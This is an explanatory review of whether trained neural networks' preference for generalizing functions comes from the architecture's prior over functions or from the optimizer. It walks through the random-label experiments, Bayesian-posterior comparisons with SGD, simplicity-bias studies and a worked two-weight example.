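# Architecture or optimizer: where the inductive bias of trained neural networks comes from

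## What is being separated, and why is it hard?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values called weights. Its architecture is the part that stays fixed: the number and width of its layers, how they connect, and which simple non-linear function each unit applies. Training a network means searching for weights that make its outputs match a set of labelled examples, and the optimizer is the search procedure. It is nearly always some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most quickly lowers a measure of error called the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time. A trained network is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that it also gives good answers on inputs outside the training set.

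Large networks usually have more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly but can give different outputs on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor some of the fitting functions over others. Part of that bias may already be present in the architecture, if most of the weight settings that fit the data compute sensible functions, and part may come from the optimizer. Researchers have argued over how much each contributes for more than a decade, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) still describes the published experiments as seemingly contradictory.

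### The random-label puzzle

The question took its modern form from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, and without weight decay or data augmentation (two common guards against overfitting), the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. The optimizer settings were the same in both cases, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

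This is a problem for classical statistical learning theory. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the classical theorems bound the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the whole class of functions a learner can return. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, and a class that can fit random labels has so much of it that the bound is useless. The class also stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues swapped the labels, so it cannot by itself explain the good result on real labels. Something else must determine which function in the class the learner returns.

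Even in a small problem, a huge number of functions can fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training. 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data and differ only on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picks uniformly at random among those functions does no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

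Before the random-label experiment, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, looked for the missing preference in the optimizer. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more. They conjectured that most of a large network's weight settings with zero training error "would horribly overfit", and concluded that optimization was steering training towards a solution of low complexity, perhaps one with a small norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights). The randomness of SGD did not seem to be the cause, since a non-stochastic method, batch conjugate gradient, behaved almost identically. Much of the later debate is about whether most of these weight settings do overfit.

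The results of Zhang and colleagues hint that the optimizer is not the only source of inductive bias. Like Inception, a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly when trained by SGD without weight decay or augmentation. But it scored only 52.39% on the test set, 33 points below Inception at a similar size. Architecture clearly matters for test accuracy, but it is less clear how, because changing the architecture changes both the functions that random weights tend to produce and the path that gradient descent takes.

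Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that neural networks pose a special puzzle, since much simpler models can also fit pure noise and still generalize on structured data. A polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers does both. Wilson explains this by a soft preference for simple functions within a very flexible class, together with older theorems that give stronger generalization guarantees when the learned function had high probability under a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of this kind of appeal to simplicity, because calling a preferred function "simple" does not establish that it will generalize. Even if Wilson is right, this leaves open why training finds the high-probability functions, and whether the architecture or the optimizer is responsible.

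### Prior, posterior and optimizer distribution

Separating the two contributions requires describing both in the same units. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses probabilities of functions. The parameter-function map M takes a complete setting of the weights, θ, to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the function. For experiments, Mingard and colleagues identify a function with the list of labels it gives to a fixed training set and test set, so two networks that fit the training data count as the same function if they agree on every test input.

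Now choose a probability distribution P_par over the weights. The prior over functions is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here 1[...] equals one when the condition inside holds and zero otherwise. Given a training set S, the posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

P_B(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

With noiseless labels, P(S | f) is one if f fits every training example and zero otherwise. P(S) is then the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. So conditioning on the data only rules out the functions that don't fit, and the rest keep the relative probabilities they had before training.

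Guess and check is, in principle, a very simple way to draw from this posterior. It draws random weights, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. Each draw computes a given fitting function f with probability P(f) and fails to fit the data with probability 1 − P(S), so the chance that the first success comes on draw t and computes f is (1 − P(S))^(t−1) · P(f). Summing over all t gives P(f)/P(S), which is the posterior. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats guess and check as rejection sampling, a standard way of drawing from a conditional distribution. Where the outputs are continuous and an exact fit has probability zero, one accepts any draw whose loss falls below a small threshold. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025)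 uses this version, which is equivalent to a single draw from the distribution conditioned on the loss being below that threshold.

The optimizer distribution describes ordinary training in the same terms:

P_OPT(f | S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] P_OPT(θ_end | θ_start, S) P_init(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

Mingard and colleagues drew starting weights, ran the optimizer until the network fit the data, and recorded which function the network had learned. They typically repeated this for between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, and estimated each function's probability from how often it appeared.

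These definitions include a prior because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, so choosing uniformly among weights is very different from choosing uniformly among functions. The more casual account they replace leaves this out. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, write that the architecture determines the function class while the optimizer selects a function within it. Taken literally, this attributes every preference among fitting functions to the optimizer by definition.

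### The two positions

In its pure form, the architecture position is that P_OPT(f | S) equals P_B(f | S). Gradient descent would then be a fast way of doing what guess and check does slowly. The pure optimizer position is that the two distributions differ in ways that matter for test error. If ε(f) is the test error of f, the quantity at stake is

Σ_f [P_OPT(f | S) − P_B(f | S)] · ε(f)

which is the difference in expected test error between ordinary training and guess and check. Note that this sum can be close to zero even when the distributions are far apart, if the optimizer merely moves probability between equally good functions. Matching average accuracies are therefore weaker evidence for the architecture position than matching distributions would be.

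Mingard and colleagues took a position close to the architecture view. They accepted that the choice of optimizer and its settings has second-order effects, but denied that SGD is the primary source of the bias. Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (2026), the most recent theoretical work on that side, studies a learner that picks uniformly among all the weight settings that fit the training data. They use this rule, which they call the "dumbest possible", because any success it has cannot be due to a clever optimizer. On the other side, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) presents the optimizer as a rich source of inductive bias in its own right, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check generalizes worse than gradient descent in some settings.

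The architecture position is often called the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the weight space than those that do not. Pakman and colleagues think an explanation should not stop there, because whether a function generalizes well depends on the test data as well as on the network and training set. They prefer to start from the prior's bias towards simple functions and treat large volume as a consequence of it.

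### An example with two weights

The comparison can be worked out by hand for a model that computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and is trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. The weights fit this example perfectly when w1 + 2·w2 = 5, so the solutions (w1, w2) form a line through (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0), with squared error as the loss and a small step size. The gradient is always a multiple of the training input, (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The only point on that line that fits the data is (1, 2), so training ends there. This is also the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The loss has no term that penalizes large weights, so the preference for small ones comes from the procedure and its starting point. This kind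 of preference is called an implicit bias.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same argument for linear models in general. SGD started from zero keeps the weights in the span of the training inputs, and the only interpolating solution in that span is the minimum-norm one. They also cautioned that a smaller norm doesn't always mean better generalization. On MNIST, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

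For guess and check, draw w1 and w2 independently from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. If one accepts any draw for which w1 + 2·w2 lands within 0.1 of 5, about one draw in 340 succeeds. As the tolerance shrinks, the accepted weights approach the distribution

(w1, w2) = (1, 2) + s · (2, −1)/√5, with s a standard Gaussian.

They are spread along the whole line and centred on (1, 2). The training example fixes the component of the weights along (1, 2) but gives no information about the perpendicular component, so that component keeps its prior spread.

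The new input (2, −1) points in that undetermined direction. The gradient-descent solution predicts 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. A guess-and-check solution predicts √5·s, which has mean 0 and variance 5. Whatever the right answer is, a single random draw has an average squared error 5 higher than gradient descent's, because its prediction has the same mean but a variance of 5. Averaging over many accepted draws would remove the difference, but guess and check returns only one.

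This result is due in large part to starting at zero, not just to gradient descent. From a standard Gaussian start, gradient descent would leave the perpendicular component at its initial value, and the final weights would have exactly the posterior distribution. Writing the same linear function in terms of different weights, or using a different optimizer, can lead to other points on the line.

### There is no prior without a distribution over weights

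The architecture's bias is undefined until someone chooses a distribution over the weights, and the formula w1·x1 + w2·x2 does not require a standard Gaussian. If each weight is instead uniform between −10 and 10, the accepted solutions are spread evenly along a segment centred on (0, 2.5), and their predictions for (2, −1) run from −27.5 to 22.5. If the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the centre returns to (1, 2) and the variance of the prediction is 0.05, compared with 5 for the standard Gaussian. The architecture and the data are the same in all three cases.

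The effect of a distribution over parameters also depends on the architecture. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) states that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning", because it produces a distribution over functions only when combined with the form of the network. There is also no neutral default. As Buzaglo and colleagues note, no truly uniform distribution exists over an infinite set such as all real-valued weights, so in practice people use distributions that resemble standard initializations.

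The choice of weight distribution matters more for some networks than for others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that widening the distribution weakened the preference for simple functions in networks with the tanh activation function, but barely changed it in networks with ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). Gradient descent usually starts from weights drawn from the same distribution, and the choice can affect its results quite differently. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that rescaling the initial weights of a ReLU network strongly affected what SGD learned but did not affect guess and check. A poor choice of scale can therefore make the optimizer seem to contribute nothing.

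### Practical obstacles

Even with every definition settled, the posterior is very hard to sample. A random labelling matches n two-class training labels with probability 2^(−n), which for 32 examples is about one in four billion. A random network's odds can be better or worse than this, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with n. Peleg and Hein therefore kept to two-class problems with very few training examples. Larger studies need other methods. Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues used a sampling method from statistical physics and restricted each weight to two values.

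Varying the architecture is no easier. Marion and Wu kept it fixed in their experiments because controlled comparisons between architectures are "delicate". Peleg and Hein made networks wider or deeper and trained each version with both SGD and guess and check. They attributed a change to the architecture if both methods responded in the same way, and to the optimizer if only SGD improved.

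## How biased is a network before it is trained?

The architecture position requires the prior over functions to meet two conditions. The prior must be far from uniform, because a function picked uniformly from those that fit the training data does no better than chance on unseen inputs. It must also favor functions that generalize on the kinds of data people care about. Researchers can test the first condition without training a network, by drawing random weights and looking at which functions the resulting networks compute.

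### Counting functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights of a small ReLU network and counted how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input. There are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

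In fact some functions came up again and again. If r is a function's rank, with the most frequent function first, the counts closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

which gives the most common function about 1% of all draws. If the same law holds across all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10^10 draws cannot measure a probability far below 10^(−10). Drawing the weights from other Gaussian or uniform distributions changed the curve very little.

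The frequent functions were also simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, but no algorithm can compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in the 128 outputs. Every high-probability function scored low. They got similar results using the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and how often changing an input bit changes the output.

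The second condition depends on the target, the function the network has to learn. The trained network's test error rose with the target's complexity, and on random targets the network did no better than picking uniformly among the functions that fit the training data. Error also rose with complexity among targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so "simple" doesn't just mean "nearly always gives the same answer".

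### Why a simple function can still be unlikely

Valle Pérez and colleagues explained the pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand.

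Frequent outputs have short descriptions because anyone who knows the map can compute each output's probability and assign code words so that an output with probability P gets about −log2 P bits. An output with probability 1/1000 then takes about ten bits to describe, plus the bits needed to describe the map. For a neural network, the map has a short description because it only reads in the weights and evaluates the network on every input. So a function that needs 100 bits to describe cannot have a probability anywhere near 1/1000.

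The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased. A prior that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would also satisfy it, which is why the counting experiment was needed. The bound also doesn't set a minimum probability for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues give an example in their 2023 preprint, for functions of five bits. The function that outputs 1 exactly when the last two input bits are equal is very simple, and its 32 outputs are 1001 repeated eight times, but it never appeared in 10^8 random draws.

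Such cases are common in other maps too, according to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022). *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) attributes them to simple inputs. In three maps, including a seven-input perceptron (a network with no hidden layer), outputs further below the bound came from simpler inputs. For a network, a simple input to the map is an unusually regular setting of the weights. Few settings are regular, so these functions have little total probability, and a randomly drawn function usually lies fairly close to the bound. But a simple target function is not necessarily likely, because it also has to be simple in a way that suits the architecture.

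### Weakening the preference on purpose

The evidence so far is a correlation between what random networks compute and what trained networks learn well. Earlier work could not change the preference for simplicity by much, so some other property of neural networks might have caused the good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) noted this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, and found a way to change the preference in networks with tanh activations.

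In a deep tanh network, the spread of the weights, σ_w, determines whether the internal representations of two similar inputs converge or drift apart as they pass through the layers. They converge when σ_w is small. When it is large, in what is called the chaotic regime, they drift apart until the network treats the inputs as unrelated. In the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and infinite σ_w, the outputs for any two different inputs are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, and therefore independent. Each output is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so every labelling of m inputs has probability 2^(−m), which is a uniform prior. Raising σ_w moves a finite network some way towards that limit.

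Mingard and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on seven-bit functions, with σ_w between 1 and 8. For each target, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts to zero error on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more test errors than those with σ_w = 1, while on very complex targets both did badly. The most common solution at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, whereas the solutions at σ_w = 8 were typically more complex.

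The network with σ_w = 8 did badly even though its prior still leans heavily towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Even so large a preference for individual simple functions can be too weak to prevent overfitting, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. This is close to what they measured at σ_w = 1. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

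On images, too, fully connected tanh networks generalized worse as σ_w or depth increased, whether trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the networks with a stronger simplicity bias.

### What the intervention leaves open

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the network, the data and the training algorithm stayed the same and accuracy moved in the direction the prior predicts. However, σ_w also sets the scale of the initial weights, so the experiment changed both the prior and the optimizer's starting point.

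In the example with two weights, drawing w1 and w2 with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1 raises the variance of guess and check's prediction for the input (2, −1) from 5 to 320. Gradient descent starting from weights drawn the same way also gives a variance of 320. Its predictions got worse because of where it started, since gradient descent from (0, 0) predicts 0 whatever prior one chooses. Someone who saw only the trained models might wrongly blame the wider prior.

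In real networks, the initial weight scale can also affect training even when it doesn't change the prior. Peleg and Hein's rescaled ReLU networks are one example. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (*Neural Redshift*, 2024) found another in ReLU networks trained to reproduce a photograph from some of its pixels. The initial weight scale changed the learned image, even though it had no visible effect on the complexity of random ReLU networks. They attribute the change in the image to the difficulty of optimizing from large weights.

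Mingard and colleagues partly answered this by computing the posterior for a similar task with a Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent. It closely matched the results from trained networks. They also multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. The product roughly predicted how complex the learned functions would be at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. These results suggest that the weaker prior accounts for much of the fall in accuracy, though training from large weights may also have contributed. A stricter test is whether SGD finds individual functions as often as the posterior predicts.

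Their claim also covers only why large networks generalize at all. They don't explain why one reasonable network does better than another, though they expect SGD to contribute to that difference, particularly through feature learning.

### Simplicity depends on the design

The tanh results already suggest that a preference for simple functions is not built into every network. Teney and colleagues examined this more widely. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs, evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid, and treated the result as a grayscale image. One of their complexity measures was the average frequency in the image:

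C(f) = Σ_k |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ_k |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k, so a smooth image scores low and a noisy one scores high. Measures based on polynomials and on Lempel-Ziv compression gave closely correlated results.

Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight scale. The results differ because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so larger weights mostly stretch the function. A tanh unit, by contrast, levels off at −1 and 1, so larger weights turn its smooth slope into something close to a step, and layers of steps produce many abrupt changes.

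Other components also affected complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU. Width had no effect. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 behaved similarly. They produced fairly repetitive sequences with their standard components, and more complex ones when the activation function was replaced with tanh or sine.

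Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by fixing a set of sine waves and letting training adjust only their strengths and offsets. Gradient descent fitted the training pixels of a photograph perfectly, but the predictions for the remaining pixels looked essentially random. This is evidence against the pure optimizer position, because gradient descent did not supply a useful preference when the architecture lacked one.

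A low preferred complexity is also not always an advantage. In one task, the input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M. Smaller values of M make the label change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4 but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations generalized for all three values if the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a well-chosen constant α. The best α was larger for targets whose labels changed more often. Some activations failed even with a tuned α, so matching the target's complexity is not enough.

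They used α instead of larger weights to avoid side effects on optimization, but some remain. The network behaves as if its weights were αW, and α also changes how far each training step moves those effective weights. So this experiment has a milder version of the confound in the chaotic-regime experiment.

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues attached a band of color to images of digits, so that in training both the color and the digit predicted the label. Networks with small α relied on the color, which is the simpler cue. As α increased, accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate value and then fell.

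Another experiment by Teney and colleagues bears on whether the starting point or the architecture matters more. They trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying waves and then on smoother ones. The high frequencies persisted for a while but eventually disappeared, so starting from a complex function did not lead to a complex solution. The high frequencies lasted longer in tanh networks, even after the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves only the distribution of weight sizes. So some of the complexity in tanh networks comes from the scale of the weights, which may be how a large σ_w still affects the function after training. These results are preliminary, and gradient descent could be partly responsible for the return to smooth functions in ReLU networks.

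In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned a separate activation function for each task. On several tasks, ReLU was a poor choice, and the learned activations did better by making complex functions more likely. On image classification, the best learned activations were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother variant GELU. This result fits a suggestion in *Neural Redshift* that ReLU, residual connections and normalization became popular partly because researchers kept what worked on real data, where simple patterns are common.

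## Does stochastic gradient descent find functions as often as random sampling would?

If the prior explains what trained networks learn, SGD should find each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues compared the two frequencies directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). The results support much of their case that the inductive bias comes from the architecture, though the optimizer's second-order effects can more than double the test error.

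### Counting the functions that training finds

The main experiment used MNIST digits labeled even or odd. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. It trained on 10,000 images and was tested on 100. Functions that fit the training data differ only in how they label the test images, so there are 2^100 of them (about 10^30). The correct test labels are used only to count a function's errors.

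Mingard and colleagues estimated the optimizer distribution by training a million networks with SGD. They stopped each run after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which the network reached perfect training accuracy, and discarded runs that never fit the data.

They estimated the posterior in the Gaussian-process limit, where a random network's outputs are jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on the architecture. Using the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian on some of its values, one can fix the outputs on the training images and draw the outputs on the test images directly. The sign of each output gives the label.

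The formula applies when the loss is mean squared error and the two labels are −1 and 1. Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The posterior has no exact formula under cross-entropy, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian, using a method called expectation propagation.

### How close the match is

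With squared error, the same few tens of functions, out of 10^30, made up 90% of the probability under both stochastic gradient descent and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The most likely function made one error on the 100 test images. More than half of all functions that fit the training data make between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer.

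Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on other tasks. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, which they divided into two groups. IMDb contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Ionosphere is a small dataset with 34 measurements per example. They used a convolutional network for some of the clothing experiments and an LSTM, a network that processes text in sequence, for the reviews. The table gives results for squared error, which allowed them to sample the posterior without expectation propagation. "Shared" is the percentage of each method's probability that lies on functions that both methods found.

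| Task and network | Optimizer | Training / test examples | Test error: optimizer | Test error: posterior | Shared: optimizer | Shared: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| IMDb, LSTM | Adadelta | 45,000 / 50 | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
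| Ionosphere, fully connected | Adam | 301 / 50 | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomized | SGD | 10,000 / 50 | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, both methods returned one particular function more than 99% of the time. The low overlap on IMDb is partly due to small samples, since Mingard and colleagues were limited to 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior draws.

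In the last row, SGD and posterior sampling clearly do not match. SGD still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favored, but three quarters of its probability was on functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, and its test error was more than twice theirs. The match also weakened with less data. When Mingard and colleagues cut the MNIST training set to 1,000 images, only about 40% of the probability for Adagrad, another variant of SGD, was on functions that posterior sampling also found.

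Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an infinitely wide network. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, but its samples did not include functions that account for about a third of SGD's probability. So although the accuracies were similar, the posterior was closer to SGD than the kernel was.

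### Why a search might reproduce the posterior

It isn't obvious why gradient descent, which follows a slope, should reach functions in proportion to their share of weight space. Mingard and colleagues offered an informal argument. Each function has a volume, which is its prior probability, and a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function. If volumes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude and everything else that affects the basins differs by much less, functions with large volumes will usually have large basins.

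If this argument is right, the match should weaken when the volumes are more alike. Randomizing labels had that effect, since it made the posterior less strongly biased toward accurate functions. Theories of SGD as a sampler usually require training to run until it settles into a steady distribution, but this argument doesn't. In one of those theories, from *Almost Bayesian* (2025), SGD's solutions agree with an approximate posterior only after the SGD distribution is adjusted by tempering.

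The architecture position may only require that stochastic gradient descent roughly match random sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the literal claim that training samples from the posterior as "likely false for real-world neural networks". It keeps a weaker version, in which the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimizer only has to choose among low-loss weights without favoring some too heavily.

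### What the optimizer changes

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer, so differences between optimizers must come from training. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight, using cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images. The average test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad.

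Batch size mattered about as much. With Adam, the error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as at batch size 128. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128. With squared error, larger batches instead gave better results because training ended more often at a few accurate functions.

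Training for 64 more epochs after the network had fit the data lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% but left RMSprop's almost unchanged. The extra training also generally brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior.

These effects are small compared with the 50% error of a randomly chosen fitting function, but they are large for anyone choosing an optimizer, because the worst setting made 2.6 times as many errors as the best while the posterior stayed the same. However, the best and worst settings differ by less than two errors on the 100 test images, and Mingard and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for other test sets or after more tuning.

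### What agreement on a log scale allows

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the study, presented its results in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One commenter objected that many of the plots showed large differences between SGD and random sampling and had no statistical measure of fit. A strong correlation shows that the architecture contributes to the bias, but the remaining differences must also be small to show that SGD contributes little.

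The probabilities in these plots run over many orders of magnitude, so the axes are logarithmic and a several-fold difference looks minor. Suppose that the posterior gives probability 0.9 to a function with one error on 100 test images and 0.1 to a function with ten errors. Suppose also that the optimizer finds each of them half the time. The first probability is off by a factor of 1.8 and the second by a factor of five. If two rarer functions have probabilities of 10^(−4) and 10^(−8) under both methods, the correlation between the logarithms of the probabilities is above 0.99. Yet the expected test error is

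0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 10% = 1.9% for the posterior, and

0.5 · 1% + 0.5 · 10% = 5.5% for the optimizer.

With the roles exchanged, the optimizer would remove about two thirds of the errors that guess and check makes.

A milder version of this occurred in the one system small enough to actually run guess and check. Mingard and colleagues took the network with seven binary inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied, used 32 of the 128 possible inputs as training data, and drew random weights 10^10 times. For every target they tried, SGD's probabilities were similar in size to those from guess and check. However, with cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently favored the most likely functions, about doubling the probability of the top one. They acknowledged that this difference can matter for average error, because a single function dominates in this system.

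The commenter later accepted the architecture position because of a rough estimate. Functions with posterior probability above 10^(−10) typically have an error of about 5%, and SGD mostly finds functions in that range, also with an error of around 5%. So the posterior accounts for most of the generalization, although the commenter noted that the estimate can't rule out a small contribution from SGD. The estimate is too coarse to distinguish 1% error from 3%, though it can distinguish 5% from 50%.

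The plots also contain fewer independent comparisons than their hundreds of points suggest. Mingard and colleagues found that a few test images were far harder than the rest and that errors on different images were close to independent, so they could predict a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities for each image. Once SGD and the posterior agree on how hard those few images are, they will agree on many functions. Two learners with somewhat different biases might also agree on how hard those images are, though the neural tangent kernel shows that such agreement isn't automatic. Skalse added that very flexible learners should not be expected to generalize at all, so it would be odd if neural networks and Gaussian processes both generalized for unrelated reasons.

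### Approximations, small tests and early stopping

The image and text experiments all rely on the infinite-width formula. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit, and the seven-bit experiment, which doesn't use the formula, supports their results at a small scale. Finite networks can still behave differently from infinitely wide ones. Peleg and Hein later found that added width improved networks trained by SGD but not randomly drawn ones.

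Expectation propagation is less reliable. In the seven-bit system, it greatly underestimated the probabilities of the more complex functions. In the larger experiments, Mingard and colleagues multiplied its estimates by a constant so that the probabilities of the functions they had found summed to one. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for Ionosphere and 115,000 for the LSTM. These cross-entropy plots are therefore evidence only about relative probabilities. For the LSTM, the smaller squared-error experiment in the table is better evidence.

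The experiments used only two labels and at most 100 test examples to limit the computation required. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed, because each function's probability shrinks so quickly. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results. Another commenter objected that treating a function as a list of labels ignores the geometry of continuous inputs, such as whether two images are close together. Skalse answered that counting functions requires some way of grouping them, and that different measures of complexity had given similar results.

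Counting functions also works only on easy tasks, because a function has to appear repeatedly before anyone can estimate its probability. Mingard and colleagues suggested that the optimizer may have more influence on tasks with higher error, and the experiment with randomized labels supports this.

A further concern was that training that stops as soon as the network fits the data ends near the edge of the region of weights that fit, whereas guess and check can land anywhere inside it. In a space with very many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge, so this difference may matter less than it seems. Skalse also pointed out that extra training changed the probabilities only modestly.

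Skalse conceded that the correspondence holds only for some distributions of starting weights. A network that always starts with all its weights at zero will not behave like a sampler from a Gaussian prior, as the example with two weights showed.

Skalse's "kind of" also allows for SGD following the prior closely while adding a further preference for simple functions. Exact Bayesian sampling could then generalize worse than SGD, even though most of the inductive bias would come from the prior.

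### Margins larger than a typical draw's

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *On the Implicit Biases of Architecture and Gradient Descent*, found that gradient descent can improve on the prior by selecting functions with a much larger margin than typical draws from the Gaussian-process posterior. They estimated the posterior's average test error and found that it was better than chance, so typical networks that fit the training data generalize fairly well. The large-margin functions did substantially better, but random sampling would rarely find them because they are improbable under the posterior.

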